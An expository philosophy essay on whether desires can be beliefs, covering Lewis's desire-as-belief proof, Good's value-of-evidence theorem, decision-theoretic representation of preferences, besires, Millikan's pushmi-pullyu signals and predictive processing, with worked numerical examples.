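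Even if a desire isn't an appearance, it can still give someone a reason to act. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, gives the example of someone who seems to see a pink elephant in the corner of the room. That experience is a reason to go to hospital, whether or not there is an elephant, because such experiences are a bad sign. Similarly, someone with a compulsive desire to wash his hands for the sixth time has a reason to wash them if that will bring him relief, although the desire doesn't reveal anything good about washing. Archer argues that nobody has shown that desires also give reasons by putting people in touch with what is good, and that as guides to action they may be no more rational than flipping a coin.

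### What would count against a final desire?

Suppose Vera collects old coins for no further purpose, and her sister Joan sees no point in it. They agree about what the coins cost, how long it takes to find them and how much Vera enjoys collecting them. If Gregory is right, and nothing counts in favour of collecting coins, then Vera's desire is a false belief. Someone who wrongly believes there is milk in the fridge can find out by looking, but it is hard to say what Vera could discover that would show her that her desire is false.

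Gregory could reply that people settle some questions without looking. Jim didn't learn that 2 + 2 = 4 by inspecting the world, and reflection can sometimes change a final desire too. Imagine a woman who wants to help her neighbours, but only the ones in odd-numbered houses. If someone asks her what is different about the others, she may find no answer and come to want to help them as well. She seems to have discovered that she was wrong. A Humean would say instead that reflection made her desires more coherent. As Baker explains, Humeans often criticise desires for clashing with one another rather than for having mistaken objects. I think the example favours neither account, since both predict that she will change her mind.

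The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that doesn't treat them as beliefs. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would fade once the person had gone over the known facts clearly and often enough. If thinking vividly and often about how she spends her weekends made Vera lose interest in coins, her desire would fail the test. Facts can influence final desires in this way, but the influence is causal. A man who thinks vividly and often about how his stomach digests food might stop enjoying eating, and nobody would say he had found out that eating wasn't worthwhile.

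Disappointment is a more promising candidate for correcting a desire. A singer who has always wanted to be famous becomes famous, finds that it means nothing to her, and stops wanting it. She may well say she was wrong to want it. If she would never have wanted fame had she known how it would feel, she wanted it for the feeling, and her mistake was a false belief about how fame would feel. If she would have wanted it anyway, it is unclear why the lack of feeling should count against her desire. The father who wants his daughter to be happy after his death can't be disappointed in this way, because he never hoped to get anything out of her happiness. His desire could still change, but he couldn't learn that it was a mistake from the experience of getting what he wanted.

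### Starving without being wrong

The world can also change what creatures want through natural selection, without any of them learning anything. Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is a pure desire to eat, which doesn't derive from any other desire and helps keep the body supplied with energy. An animal born without hunger could see and recognise food, but it would never feel an urge to eat and would soon starve. Its relatives that felt hunger would survive and have young, so hunger would spread. Selection works against the lack of a useful desire just as it works against a harmful one, such as a taste for poisonous berries.

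But the animal's lack of hunger wasn't false. The animal didn't believe that the food was poisonous or that its stomach was full, and it could have been right about everything around it.

The blog post *Pleasure and Desire* presents a view of pleasure that might seem to challenge this. On that view, pleasure and displeasure carry information about what is good or bad for an animal's survival and reproduction, so they can be correct or incorrect. A starving animal that found food unpleasant would then be getting something wrong, like a fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty. An animal that never feels hunger is more like a car without a gauge, which will also run out of fuel but gives no false reading.

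Even where such feelings carry information, what helps an animal reproduce isn't the same as what it has reason to want. People who want no children leave fewer descendants than people who want many, but that doesn't make their desire a mistake.

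## What does decision theory show about revising beliefs and keeping values?

Hume lost his desire for the fruit but not his desire for delicious things. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, represents this kind of change with numbers. The most useful version here is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey described a person by two functions. P(A) is how probable she thinks A is, from 0 to 1. V(A) is the *desirability* of A, roughly how much she would welcome the news that A is true.

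### An average over possible worlds

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, including every detail that the person cares about. Most propositions are true in many worlds, some better than others. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, writes Jeffrey's formula as a sum over worlds:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) u(w)

The desirability of A is the average value of the worlds in which A holds, with the value u(w) of each world w weighted by P(w | A), the probability of w given A.

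Suppose that Nadia has a job offer and cares only about what her boss would be like. Working for a good boss is worth 10 to her and working for a bad one is worth −10. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the boss is good, so the desirability of taking the job is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

A former employee then convinces Nadia that the boss is bad. In Jeffrey's theory, people usually revise their beliefs by *conditionalization*, the rule that on learning E, the new probability of A is the old probability of A given E. The probability that the boss is bad rises from 0.3 to 1, and the desirability of the job falls from 4 to −10. Working for a bad boss was already worth −10 to Nadia, so she has changed her belief about what this job would be like while still wanting the same kind of job.

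A final desire helps to determine how much someone values each possible world, but it isn't quite the same thing as those values. A father who wants his daughter to be happy for its own sake will value worlds in which she is happy more highly, other things being equal. But the desirability of "my daughter is happy" is an average of the values of those worlds, so it can fall if he learns that she is happy because she has joined a cult, even if his final desire is as strong as ever.

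Whether learning leaves the value of a world unchanged also depends on how we set the scale. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that Jeffrey gave a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", a fixed desirability of 0, because it is never news. Suppose Nadia has already signed the contract and expects a value of 4. On Jeffrey's scale, a good boss is then worth 6 to her and a bad one −14, since these are the differences from what she expects. Once she knows that the boss is bad, a bad boss is no longer news and has a desirability of 0, while a good boss would be worth 20. Both numbers have gone up by 14, so she still prefers a good boss by 20. On a fixed scale like Williams's, the numbers for the worlds don't change.

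Decision theorists can also describe people whose values change. *Supposition and Choice* distinguishes between changes in expected value that come from changed probabilities and "valuational" changes, which come from changed underlying values. Bradley (2007) models deliberation in which people revise both beliefs and preferences. So the mathematics allows Nadia to come to like bad bosses, but conditionalization could never bring this about, because it only changes probabilities.

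### Why the truth is useful to people with opposite goals

Suppose Nadia can turn the job down, and that turning it down is worth 0 to her. If she had to decide before finding anything out, she would accept, with an expected value of 4. If she could meet the boss first and learn for certain what he is like, she would accept only if he was good. Her expected value would then be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the meeting is worth 3 to her.

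The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, a coherent agent never prefers to ignore free evidence, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains. Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had partly anticipated it in 1931. Good used Leonard Savage's decision theory, which differs from Jeffrey's, but the two theories agree about Nadia's case because her decision doesn't affect what the boss is like.

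The proof relies on the fact that Nadia can still do whatever she would have done without the evidence. If e stands for what she might learn and a for what she might do, then

Σ P(e) maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) V(a, e),

where V(a, e) is the expected value of doing a given e. On the left, she chooses the best option for each thing she might learn. On the right, she has to choose one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always pick the same option every time.

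Inconclusive evidence can also be worth having. Suppose Nadia can only ask a former colleague, who judges bosses correctly four times out of five. She will accept if his report is favourable and decline if it isn't. The chance of a favourable report is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with a good boss and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 with a bad one. Her expected value is 5.6 − 0.6 = 5, still better than 4. There is a 14 per cent chance that the colleague will talk her out of a good job, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that evidence will help every time. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to evidence that changes people's probabilities without making them certain of anything.

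The theorem also requires the evidence to be free in the strong sense that getting it does no harm. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". If the boss resents candidates who ask about him, Nadia's questions could turn a good boss into a bad one. In Papineau's example, John didn't take the cancer test, and the knowledge would have made him miserable. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for some people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, given plausible rules for how they should choose.

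None of this depends on what Nadia wants. Suppose Omar, a reporter who writes about terrible workplaces, gets the same offer. For him a bad boss is worth 10 and a good one −10. Without more information, taking the job is worth −4 to him, so he declines and gets 0. If he could meet the boss first, he would accept whenever the boss was bad, and his expected value would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the meeting is worth 3 to him, as it is to Nadia. The gains are always equal when two people with opposite values and the same beliefs choose between the same two options. With more options the gains can differ, but neither can be negative.

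### Is there a similar argument for changing one's values?

Suppose someone offers Nadia a pill that would give her Omar's values, and she will meet the boss before deciding about the job. If she takes the pill, she will accept the job only if the boss is bad. By her present values, taking the pill has an expected value of 0.3 × (−10) = −3, which is 10 less than the expected value of 7 if she refuses it.

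The same reasoning applies to any change of values that affects only what she chooses later. Judged by her present values, the option her new values rank highest can't be better than the one her present values rank highest. She can have a reason to take the pill if it has other effects, such as earning her a payment or ridding her of an unwanted craving. But that reason would come from her present values and wouldn't be evidence that they were wrong.

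If she took the pill, she would judge by her new values that taking it had been a good idea, and she would refuse another pill to change back. She would have reason to keep whichever set of values she had, so this argument can't show that either set is better.

A pill that changed Nadia's beliefs without any evidence would also look bad to her, so we can't yet conclude that decision theory treats beliefs and values differently. If the pill convinced her that the boss was probably bad, she would turn down an offer that she now values at 4. Good's theorem only supports changing beliefs in response to evidence. Decision theory has a rule for doing that, but no rule for changing the values of worlds in response to evidence.

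But decision theorists build that difference into the theory, so Good's theorem can't show that values don't answer to evidence. Someone who thinks they do, like Gregory, who says that desires are beliefs about reasons, might reply that Nadia could learn that a pleasant boss matters less than she thought. To represent this in the theory, we would need a belief that the evidence could change, and an obvious candidate is the belief that a certain outcome would be good.

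### Lewis's proof

The American philosopher David Lewis studied this proposal in a 1988 paper and a 1996 sequel. *Desire as belief*, the earlier paper (reprinted as Lewis 1999), starts with a challenge to the Humean theory of motivation. In Lewis's example, your philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, an old friend of yours who is sensible and fair-minded, and Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have made you act against your desires.

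Lewis answered that some desires are warm and others are cold. You would enjoy having Neiss as a colleague, and you don't feel any enthusiasm about hiring the best candidate, but you still want to do it. An opponent might then say that this cold desire is really just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis tried to refute a precise version of that view. Let A° be the proposition that A is good. The *desire-as-belief* thesis says that for every proposition A and every rational person,

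V(A) = P(A°).

To compare desirability with degree of belief, Lewis put desirability on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated goodness as all or nothing. On this scale, if you are 80 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, the desirability of Meane's getting it should be 0.8. Another version of his proof allows for degrees of goodness.

Lewis considered the thesis anti-Humean. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that many Humeans could accept it, because it only says which desires a rational person has. Smith's version of the Humean theory, for example, allows that reason requires some desires. So if Lewis's proof works, it is a problem for anyone who thinks that rational people want things exactly as much as they believe them to be good.

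In its simpler 1996 form, the proof assumes that the thesis holds both before and after a person learns something. Suppose that you learn A. The desirability of A is an average over the worlds where A holds, weighted by their probability given A, and learning A doesn't affect those weights. So V(A) stays the same. But your new probability for A° is your old probability for A° given A. If the thesis held before and still holds,

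P(A° | A) = P(A°).

A and A° have to be *independent*, so learning that Meane got the job must not make you any more or less confident that it was good. The thesis requires this to hold however much you have already learned, which is impossible except in trivial cases.

Suppose A and A° are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. The four possible combinations of their truth and falsity then each have a probability of 1/4. You then learn only that at least one of A and A° is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false, and the other three each now have a probability of 1/3.

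| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or A is good" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and A is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and A isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and A is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and A isn't good | 1/4 | 0 |

A and A° now each have a probability of 2/3. If they were still independent, the probability that both are true would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is 1/3. The thesis also fails, because the probability that A is good has risen to 2/3 while the desirability of A is still 1/2. The desirability hasn't changed because the news didn't rule out any world in which A holds or change the relative probabilities of those worlds.

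Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that weaker versions of the thesis also fail, such as the claim that desirability is merely proportional to, or nearly equal to, the probability of goodness. In the example, the ratio between the two falls from 1 to 3/4, and in other cases they can differ much more.

### Can the thesis be saved?

Williams thinks the natural way to resist the proof is to deny that a person can learn just any proposition. It is strange to be told that either Meane got the job or it would be good if Meane did, and nothing more. Perhaps real news about what happened always changes our opinions about what is good as well. This would block the proof, but it relies heavily on the example being strange. A trustworthy colleague who knew whether Meane got the job and whether it would be good could tell you that much and refuse to say more.

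Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, escapes the proof with a different equation:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

On this view, you want A as much as you would expect it to be good if it were true. In the example, you want A to degree 1/2 both before and after the news, because half of the probability of A lies in worlds where A is good. An anti-Humean could also naturally say this. If you wonder whether to want Meane to get the job, you consider how good it would be if it happened.

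Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis took Price's equation to amount to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Any two rational people who started with the same beliefs and learned the same things would then have to want the same things. Lewis didn't claim to refute this view, but he called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form", because he wanted to test a view on which such people could still differ in what they value.

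Campbell answers that G could be a different proposition for each person, so that Vera's might be about coins and Joan's about something else, which does allow them to have different desires. But then it is hard to see why Vera's belief in her G should count as a belief that something is good, rather than as a belief that she will get what she wants. A Humean would readily accept that she has the second kind of belief.

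Campbell also objects to the proof itself. He argues that the desire-as-belief thesis already implies that P(A°) is the probability that a good state of affairs obtains, given A, so Lewis was not entitled to treat A and A° as logically independent, as the table does. But if A° is a fixed proposition, it is true in some worlds and false in others, and ruling out worlds where it is false makes it more probable. Campbell's result therefore seems to be another way of showing that no fixed proposition can do what the thesis requires, rather than a gap in Lewis's argument. Campbell notes that Lewis argued in 1976 that no proposition can always have a probability equal to a given conditional probability, but considers that argument controversial.

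Hájek and Pettit drop the assumption that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. They suggest that what it expresses may depend on the beliefs and desires of the person who thinks it, just as "I am hungry" expresses different propositions when different people say it. On the simplest view of this kind, "A is good" means that I approve of A. When you hear the news about Meane, the probability of the old proposition rises to 2/3, but the words now express a new proposition, whose probability could be 1/2, in which case the equation still holds.

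Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. He argued that if you have enough opinions, some proposition will always have the right probability, but nothing makes it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit respond that some serious moral theories do make the meaning depend on the person in this way. For example, a consequentialist may think that the right action for someone is the one that leads to the best results by that person's own probability estimates. When her estimates change, the meaning of "this is the right thing for me to do" changes too.

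This saves the equation, but it doesn't help explain how evidence could correct a desire. For Nadia to find that her belief that good bosses are worth having is false, she must be able to reject later the same claim she accepts now. If the claim changes whenever her state of mind does, she may only have stopped accepting one claim and started accepting another. Hájek and Pettit face a similar difficulty with disagreement, since one person can say she approves and another can say he doesn't without contradicting her. They answer that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That gives people a reason to talk to each other, but it assumes that they ought to agree.

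Other philosophers have tried changing the definition of desirability. In causal decision theory, the weights depend on what would happen if someone made A true, rather than on how likely each world is given A. Alex Byrne and Hájek argued in 1997 that Lewis's proof doesn't work for desirability defined this way. Williams shows that similar proofs do work for some popular formulations of causal decision theory, and argues that the version they don't apply to is objectionable for other reasons.

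*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Lewis's assumption that the desirability of A stays the same when someone learns A, because on Jeffrey's scale it becomes 0. But it gives another argument against the desire-as-belief thesis that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. The thesis would then require you to be almost 200 per cent certain that saving both would be good.

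The problem is that being sure something is good isn't the same as thinking it is very good. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed instead that a rational person wants things to a degree equal to their *expected* goodness. If saving one friend has a goodness of 1 and saving both has a goodness of 2, you can be certain of both judgements and still want to save both friends twice as much as you want to save one. Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it.

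So Lewis refuted one equation between desires and beliefs, but he didn't prove that evidence can't bear on what is worth wanting. In Broome's version, an anti-Humean can take the value of a world to be how good the person believes it is, while a Humean can take it to be how much she wants it. Jeffrey's formula gives the same result either way.

### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs and desires

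Even if we set goodness aside, a person's preferences don't always reveal how much of her attitude is belief and how much is desire. Ethan Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) states when preferences of Jeffrey's kind can be represented by probabilities and desirabilities, and how far the preferences determine both. Usually, more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities fits the same preferences.

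Suppose Iris is planning a garden party. On one reading of her preferences, she thinks dry weather and rain are equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1. On a second reading, she thinks the chance of dry weather is 3/4, and values dry weather at 2/3 and rain at −2. On both readings the party has an expected value of 0, and she ranks dry weather first, not knowing second and rain third. On the second reading she is more confident of dry weather but also more afraid of rain.

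We can get from the even-odds reading to the hopeful one with two formulas:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + ½V(A))

V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + ½V(A))

For dry weather, the probability becomes ½ × 1½ = 3/4 and the value becomes 1 ÷ 1½ = 2/3. For rain, they become ½ × ½ = 1/4 and −1 ÷ ½ = −2. The formulas work for any number of worlds, as long as every value is above −2 and the tautology has a value of 0. Probability multiplied by value stays the same for every proposition, so the new values are still averages, as Jeffrey's formula requires. V′ goes up whenever V does, so the order of preference also stays the same. This is one of many fractional linear transformations.

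Offering Iris a bet would not settle which reading is right. Suppose that she can bet on dry weather or on rain, that on the even-odds reading the prize would add 1 to the value of any outcome, and that she is indifferent between the bets. She may be indifferent because she considers dry weather and rain equally likely, but the hopeful reading can also explain her indifference. The table extends the formulas to the bets, rescaling the probabilities so that they still add up to 1.

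| | Even odds | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dry weather if she doesn't bet | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chance of dry weather if she bets on dry | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Chance of dry weather if she bets on rain | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Value of dry weather with the prize | 2 | 1 |
| Value of dry weather without it | 1 | 2/3 |
| Value of rain with the prize | 0 | 0 |
| Value of rain without it | −1 | −2 |
| Desirability of either bet | 1/2 | 2/5 |

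The hopeful reading can explain Iris's indifference only if she thinks that dry weather is more likely if she bets on it, and if the prize is worth six times as much to her when it rains. Both assumptions are odd. We can reject this reading if we know that she doesn't consider her bets a sign of the weather, but then we are relying on knowledge of her beliefs as well as her preferences between bets.

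Savage's theory avoids the problem by separating what people are uncertain about from what they care about. Probabilities belong to states, such as the weather, and values belong to consequences, such as winning a prize (Samet and Schmeidler 2022, *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*). A given consequence then has the same value in every state, so a preference between bets shows which state someone thinks is more likely. But if Iris wants to win mainly because the money would cheer her up on a rainy day, winning in the rain and winning in dry weather are different consequences. We have to know this about her before we can infer her beliefs from her bets.

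Watching how Iris responds to evidence wouldn't settle the question either. If she learns something about the weather and we conditionalize the probabilities in both readings, the readings will still imply the same preferences. In both, her probabilities change and the values of the worlds don't. So an observer could be right that she revises her beliefs and keeps her values, but wrong about what she believes and how much she values things.

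The ambiguity also affects Lewis's equation. Hájek and Pettit note that if the desirability of A equals the probability that A is good on one representation of a person, there are other representations that fit her preferences equally well but on which the two differ. So an anti-Humean who wants the equation to describe a real connection between belief and desire has to say which representation is right.

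There are several ways to choose one set of probabilities. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions two conditions that would make the probabilities unique. One is that there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the person. The formulas for Iris break down if anything is worse than −2, because its new probability would be negative. Without limits in either direction, every transformation that mixes probability with value would break down somewhere. But it is doubtful that anyone's preferences are unlimited in this way, and no finite number of choices could show that they were.

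The other condition is to treat judgements about which of two things is more likely as evidence in their own right. In *Notes to Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson (2020) cite a theorem that two probability functions are the same if they rank infinitely many propositions in the same order. Joyce (1999) also starts from both probability and preference instead of deriving probability from preference alone. We could ask Iris whether she thinks dry weather is more likely than rain. If she says they are equally likely and we have no reason to doubt her, the hopeful reading is wrong.

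An observer can't ask a rat what it believes or wants, and asking is of limited use with anyone who might not answer honestly. But the observer can look at what the rat has seen. If food has followed a light half of the time over hundreds of trials, it is more reasonable to suppose that the rat expects food half of the time than that it expects food three-quarters of the time and cares less about getting it. The same method would apply to telling a neural network's beliefs from its goals. However, the method assumes that beliefs usually follow the evidence and that desires need not, so it uses the difference between belief and desire to tell them apart.

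## Can one state be both a belief and a desire?

Some philosophers think that certain human judgements are both beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour struggling up the stairs with his shopping and goes to help. On the Humean theory, she acts on a desire to help as well as on her belief that he is struggling. John McDowell, in papers from the late 1970s, and Margaret Little, in *Virtue as Knowledge* (1997), argued that a good person's view of such a situation can be knowledge and also move her to act without a separate desire.

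Philosophers call a state like this a *besire*, a word that *A State of Besire* traces to a 1987 essay by J. E. J. Altham. A besire represents a fact, as a belief does, and motivates, as a desire does. If there are besires, facts can correct some motivation directly. Suppose the woman comes closer and sees that her neighbour is climbing the stairs with a heavy bag for exercise. She gives up her view of the situation and, with it, her motivation to help. A Humean would also expect her to lose that motivation, but would say that she still has a more general desire to help people in need. On McDowell's view, she need not have had that general desire in the first place.

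### One content or two?

Smith objected that besires are impossible. On his definition, when someone has a perception that not p, a besire that p would have to tend both to disappear, as a belief does, and to last, as a desire does. Smith called this "just plain incoherent" (quoted in Law).

The usual reply is that a besire has two contents. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, points out that someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to make racism wrong. If she reads that racist attacks have doubled, the news conflicts with what she wants but not with what she believes, so the state lasts and prompts her to act. If someone convinced her that racism was harmless, she would lose both the belief and the motivation. So no single piece of news requires the state both to last and to disappear.

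Little gave this reply, and Price had made a similar point in 1989. As Laitinen (2014) reports in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, most philosophers now seem to agree that a belief that p can't also be a desire that p, but might be a desire for something else.

Law thinks even a state with one content can have both directions, because different kinds of norm apply to beliefs and desires. Suppose he offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because it pays. These don't contradict each other, since one "ought" concerns evidence and the other concerns your interests. But the example doesn't produce a besire, because the money only gives you a reason to keep the belief. If you wanted pixies there, you would have a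 reason to find some and line them up along the wall.

### Keeping the judgement and losing the motivation

Smith also had an objection that applies even if the state has more than one content. Whenever someone seems to have a besire, he argued, we can analyse it into a belief and a desire, either of which could in principle exist without the other. Imagine a nurse who has always hurried to patients in pain. After years of night shifts, she still judges as firmly as ever that she ought to go to them, but she no longer feels any inclination to get up. If she has kept the judgement and lost the motivation, they seem to have been two states.

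A defender of McDowell can reply that the nurse hasn't kept the same view of the situation. She can still say that the patient's pain matters, but she no longer sees it in the way that used to move her to help. That may be true of some exhausted nurses. But if losing the motivation always proves that someone has lost the view, no case could ever count against besires. Humeans face the same difficulty over the depressed patients who report desires without motivation.

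The nurse's exhaustion also doesn't prove that she had two states before she got tired. Holton concludes that Smith's remaining argument is an appeal to simplicity. If beliefs and desires together can explain everything that besires would explain, we shouldn't add besires to our account of the mind.

*A State of Besire* argues that beliefs and desires can't explain hope. For example, two friends get lottery tickets for their birthdays. Both think they might win but probably won't, and both would like to win. Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw, while his friend thinks the chance is too small to get her hopes up. They have the same belief and the same desire, but only Alex hopes to win.

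The example shows that hope is more than a belief plus a desire, but not that it is a single state with both roles. Alex may also have a habit of dwelling on the win. We could then explain his hope with a belief, a desire and that habit, all of which we need to recognise anyway.

Even if moral judgements have both directions of fit, a Humean can ask which direction is dominant, meaning which one determines what the state does. If a moral judgement is a belief, the natural answer is mind-to-world, and then also having the other direction won't make the judgement motivate anyone. An anti-Humean might answer that different directions dominate for different purposes. When we ask whether the nurse's judgement is true, it is a belief like any other. When she is deciding what to do, the content of the judgement matters, and a judgement that she ought to go to a patient calls for action. This seems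 right about her reasons, but Smith's argument was about what moves people, and the exhausted nurse stays in her chair even though she recognises that she ought to go.

### A hen's food call

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, found states with both directions of fit in much simpler minds, and named them after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her main example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is *directive*, with a content something like "come here now and eat". It can get the chicks fed only if there is food where the hen is, so it is also *descriptive*, with the content "here's food now". The two halves of the call have different contents, as do the belief that racism is wrong and the desire for less of it.

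Millikan assumes that a hen's food call acts on the chick directly, so that wherever the hen finds food, the chick goes. She therefore denies that the call is just a report and an order joined together. If it were, the chick would have to form a belief that there was food near the hen, combine this with a desire to eat, infer that it should go there, and then go. In her view, such signals are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because an animal can't use a belief without goals to combine it with, or a desire without information about how to satisfy it. So having separate beliefs and desires benefits an animal only if it can already make inferences that combine them.

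An experiment with adult hens suggests that a food call can do more than trigger a movement. Science News Explores' *Chicken talk* describes how researchers let hens find three kernels of corn in half of the tests, too little to fill them up. They then played recordings of a male's food call. Hens that had already found corn searched the ground for only 3 seconds, while the others searched for 7.5 seconds on average. Alarm calls had the same effect on both groups. The researchers concluded that searching for food isn't a reflex and that the hens seem to know what the call means. Chicks may still respond automatically to their mother. But if an animal's response to a signal depends on what it already knows, the signal doesn't control its behavior as directly as Millikan assumed.

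Millikan thinks people use representations like this too. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", she ends the meeting and also describes it as over. Human intentions are probably another example. If a man intends to be in Leeds on Friday, his intention guides him there. He also treats being in Leeds as a fact he can plan around, so he turns down an invitation to dinner in London that night.

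This gives McDowell less support than it might seem to. The woman who sees her neighbour struggling with his shopping can use that fact for purposes other than helping him, such as inferring that the lift is broken or that he won't be able to answer his phone. A chick that responded to the call as Millikan describes could use the information about food only to go and eat. The woman can separate the description from the call to action, so if her view of the situation is a single state, it isn't for the reason that the hen's signal is.

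### What if both sides have to change?

Laitinen argues that no representation can have both directions of fit towards the same content. He is mainly criticising Searle's account of *declarations*, utterances like the chair's that make something so by representing it as so. Searle thinks that declarations, and thoughts with the same structure, create and maintain things like money, presidents and corporations. In an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, a group accepts that squirrel pelts are money. Its members take this to be true, and their taking it to be true makes it true.

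Suppose a list has both directions of fit and says "bananas", but there are none in the basket. Someone crosses out "bananas" to make the list match the basket, while someone else puts bananas in the basket to make it match the list. Now there are bananas in the basket but not on the list, so both have to change again, which brings back the original mismatch. When a representation has only one direction of fit, one side stays fixed while the other changes to match it. Laitinen argues that with both directions, the two sides would keep changing forever without matching.

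He thinks the problem arises regardless of whether direction of fit is about what ought to change or what tends to change. He also doesn't think it helps to say that declarations can never fail to match the world. But he leaves open whether declarations create institutions, since a thought can help create something without having two directions of fit.

The argument doesn't affect the hen's call or the besire about racism, because each of those has two contents. It also depends on each side changing completely or not at all, since bananas are either in the basket or not. But some mismatches are a matter of degree, so both sides can change partway. If a seller asks £100 for a bicycle and a buyer offers £60, they can agree on £80.

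### Wanting as a kind of expecting

According to *predictive processing*, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and works to reduce the *prediction error*, the difference between the predicted signals and the actual ones. It can do this by revising its predictions, which is how perception works on this view. It can also move the body so that the predictions come true, an option a language model doesn't have while it learns to predict a fixed body of text. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match.

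On this theory, a desire is a prediction that the body makes true. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press quote some of its supporters, who see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". A hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later.

Whether a prediction changes or gets its way depends on its *precision*, the weight that the brain gives it compared with the evidence from the senses. In the simplest case, the new estimate is a weighted average:

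new estimate = (w₁ × prediction + w₂ × signal) / (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose a robot that shakes hands stores an expected grip strength of 10, but its sensor reads 4. If its designer has given the sensor three times as much weight as the expectation, the new expectation is (1 × 10 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 5.5. If she has given the expectation three times as much weight as the sensor, it is (3 × 10 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 8.5. The robot makes this adjustment once, then squeezes until the sensor reading matches the new expectation.

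| | More weight on the sensor | More weight on the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| New expectation | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Fall in the expectation | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Rise in the grip | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If the sensor gets more weight, the robot has a limp handshake, and the stored number works mostly as a record of other people's grips. Giving the expectation more weight makes the handshake forceful, and the number then works mostly as a target. Unlike the device that either heated the room or corrected its memory, the robot partly changes the world to fit the number and partly changes the number to fit the world, in whatever proportion its designer chooses.

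The mismatch between the expectation and the grip is 6. On both settings, the two changes add up to 6, so the expectation and the grip end up equal. They would swap values, as the list and the basket did, only if the expectation fell and the grip rose by the full 6 each. So a single state can have both directions of fit, at least in the causal sense that it partly changes to match the world and partly changes the world to match it.

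### Can an expectation do the work of a desire?

The standard objection to the theory is the *dark room problem*. An animal that only had to avoid prediction errors could find a dark, quiet room, predict darkness and silence, and stay there. Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. Defenders usually answer that animals stubbornly expect good things, such as a full stomach. An animal in the dark room would get hungrier, so its prediction error would grow until it went out to eat.

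Other defenders appeal to the *free energy principle*, on which anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings. Some of them conclude that goals and desires don't really exist. But Yon and colleagues mention that the principle covers bacteria and birch trees as well as brains. If the principle is only that they all behave *as if* they were making predictions, it leaves open how each one works, and an animal's brain might follow the principle by having desires.

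Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't represent both where someone's hand is and where she wants it to be. According to the theory, when she reaches for a mug, her brain predicts that her hand is already there. To move her arm, the brain has to give less weight to the signals that show her hand still at her side. But people can monitor a reaching movement and correct it if something knocks the hand off course, so they must be keeping track of where the hand really is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they doubt that this is true of every level.

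They also mention drug users who expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is weaker evidence, because a defender can say that the user makes predictions about two different things, how the drug will feel and what she will do. A defender would find it harder to explain a user in a locked clinic who craves the drug even though she is certain she won't get it, because her expectation and her desire are both about whether she takes it.

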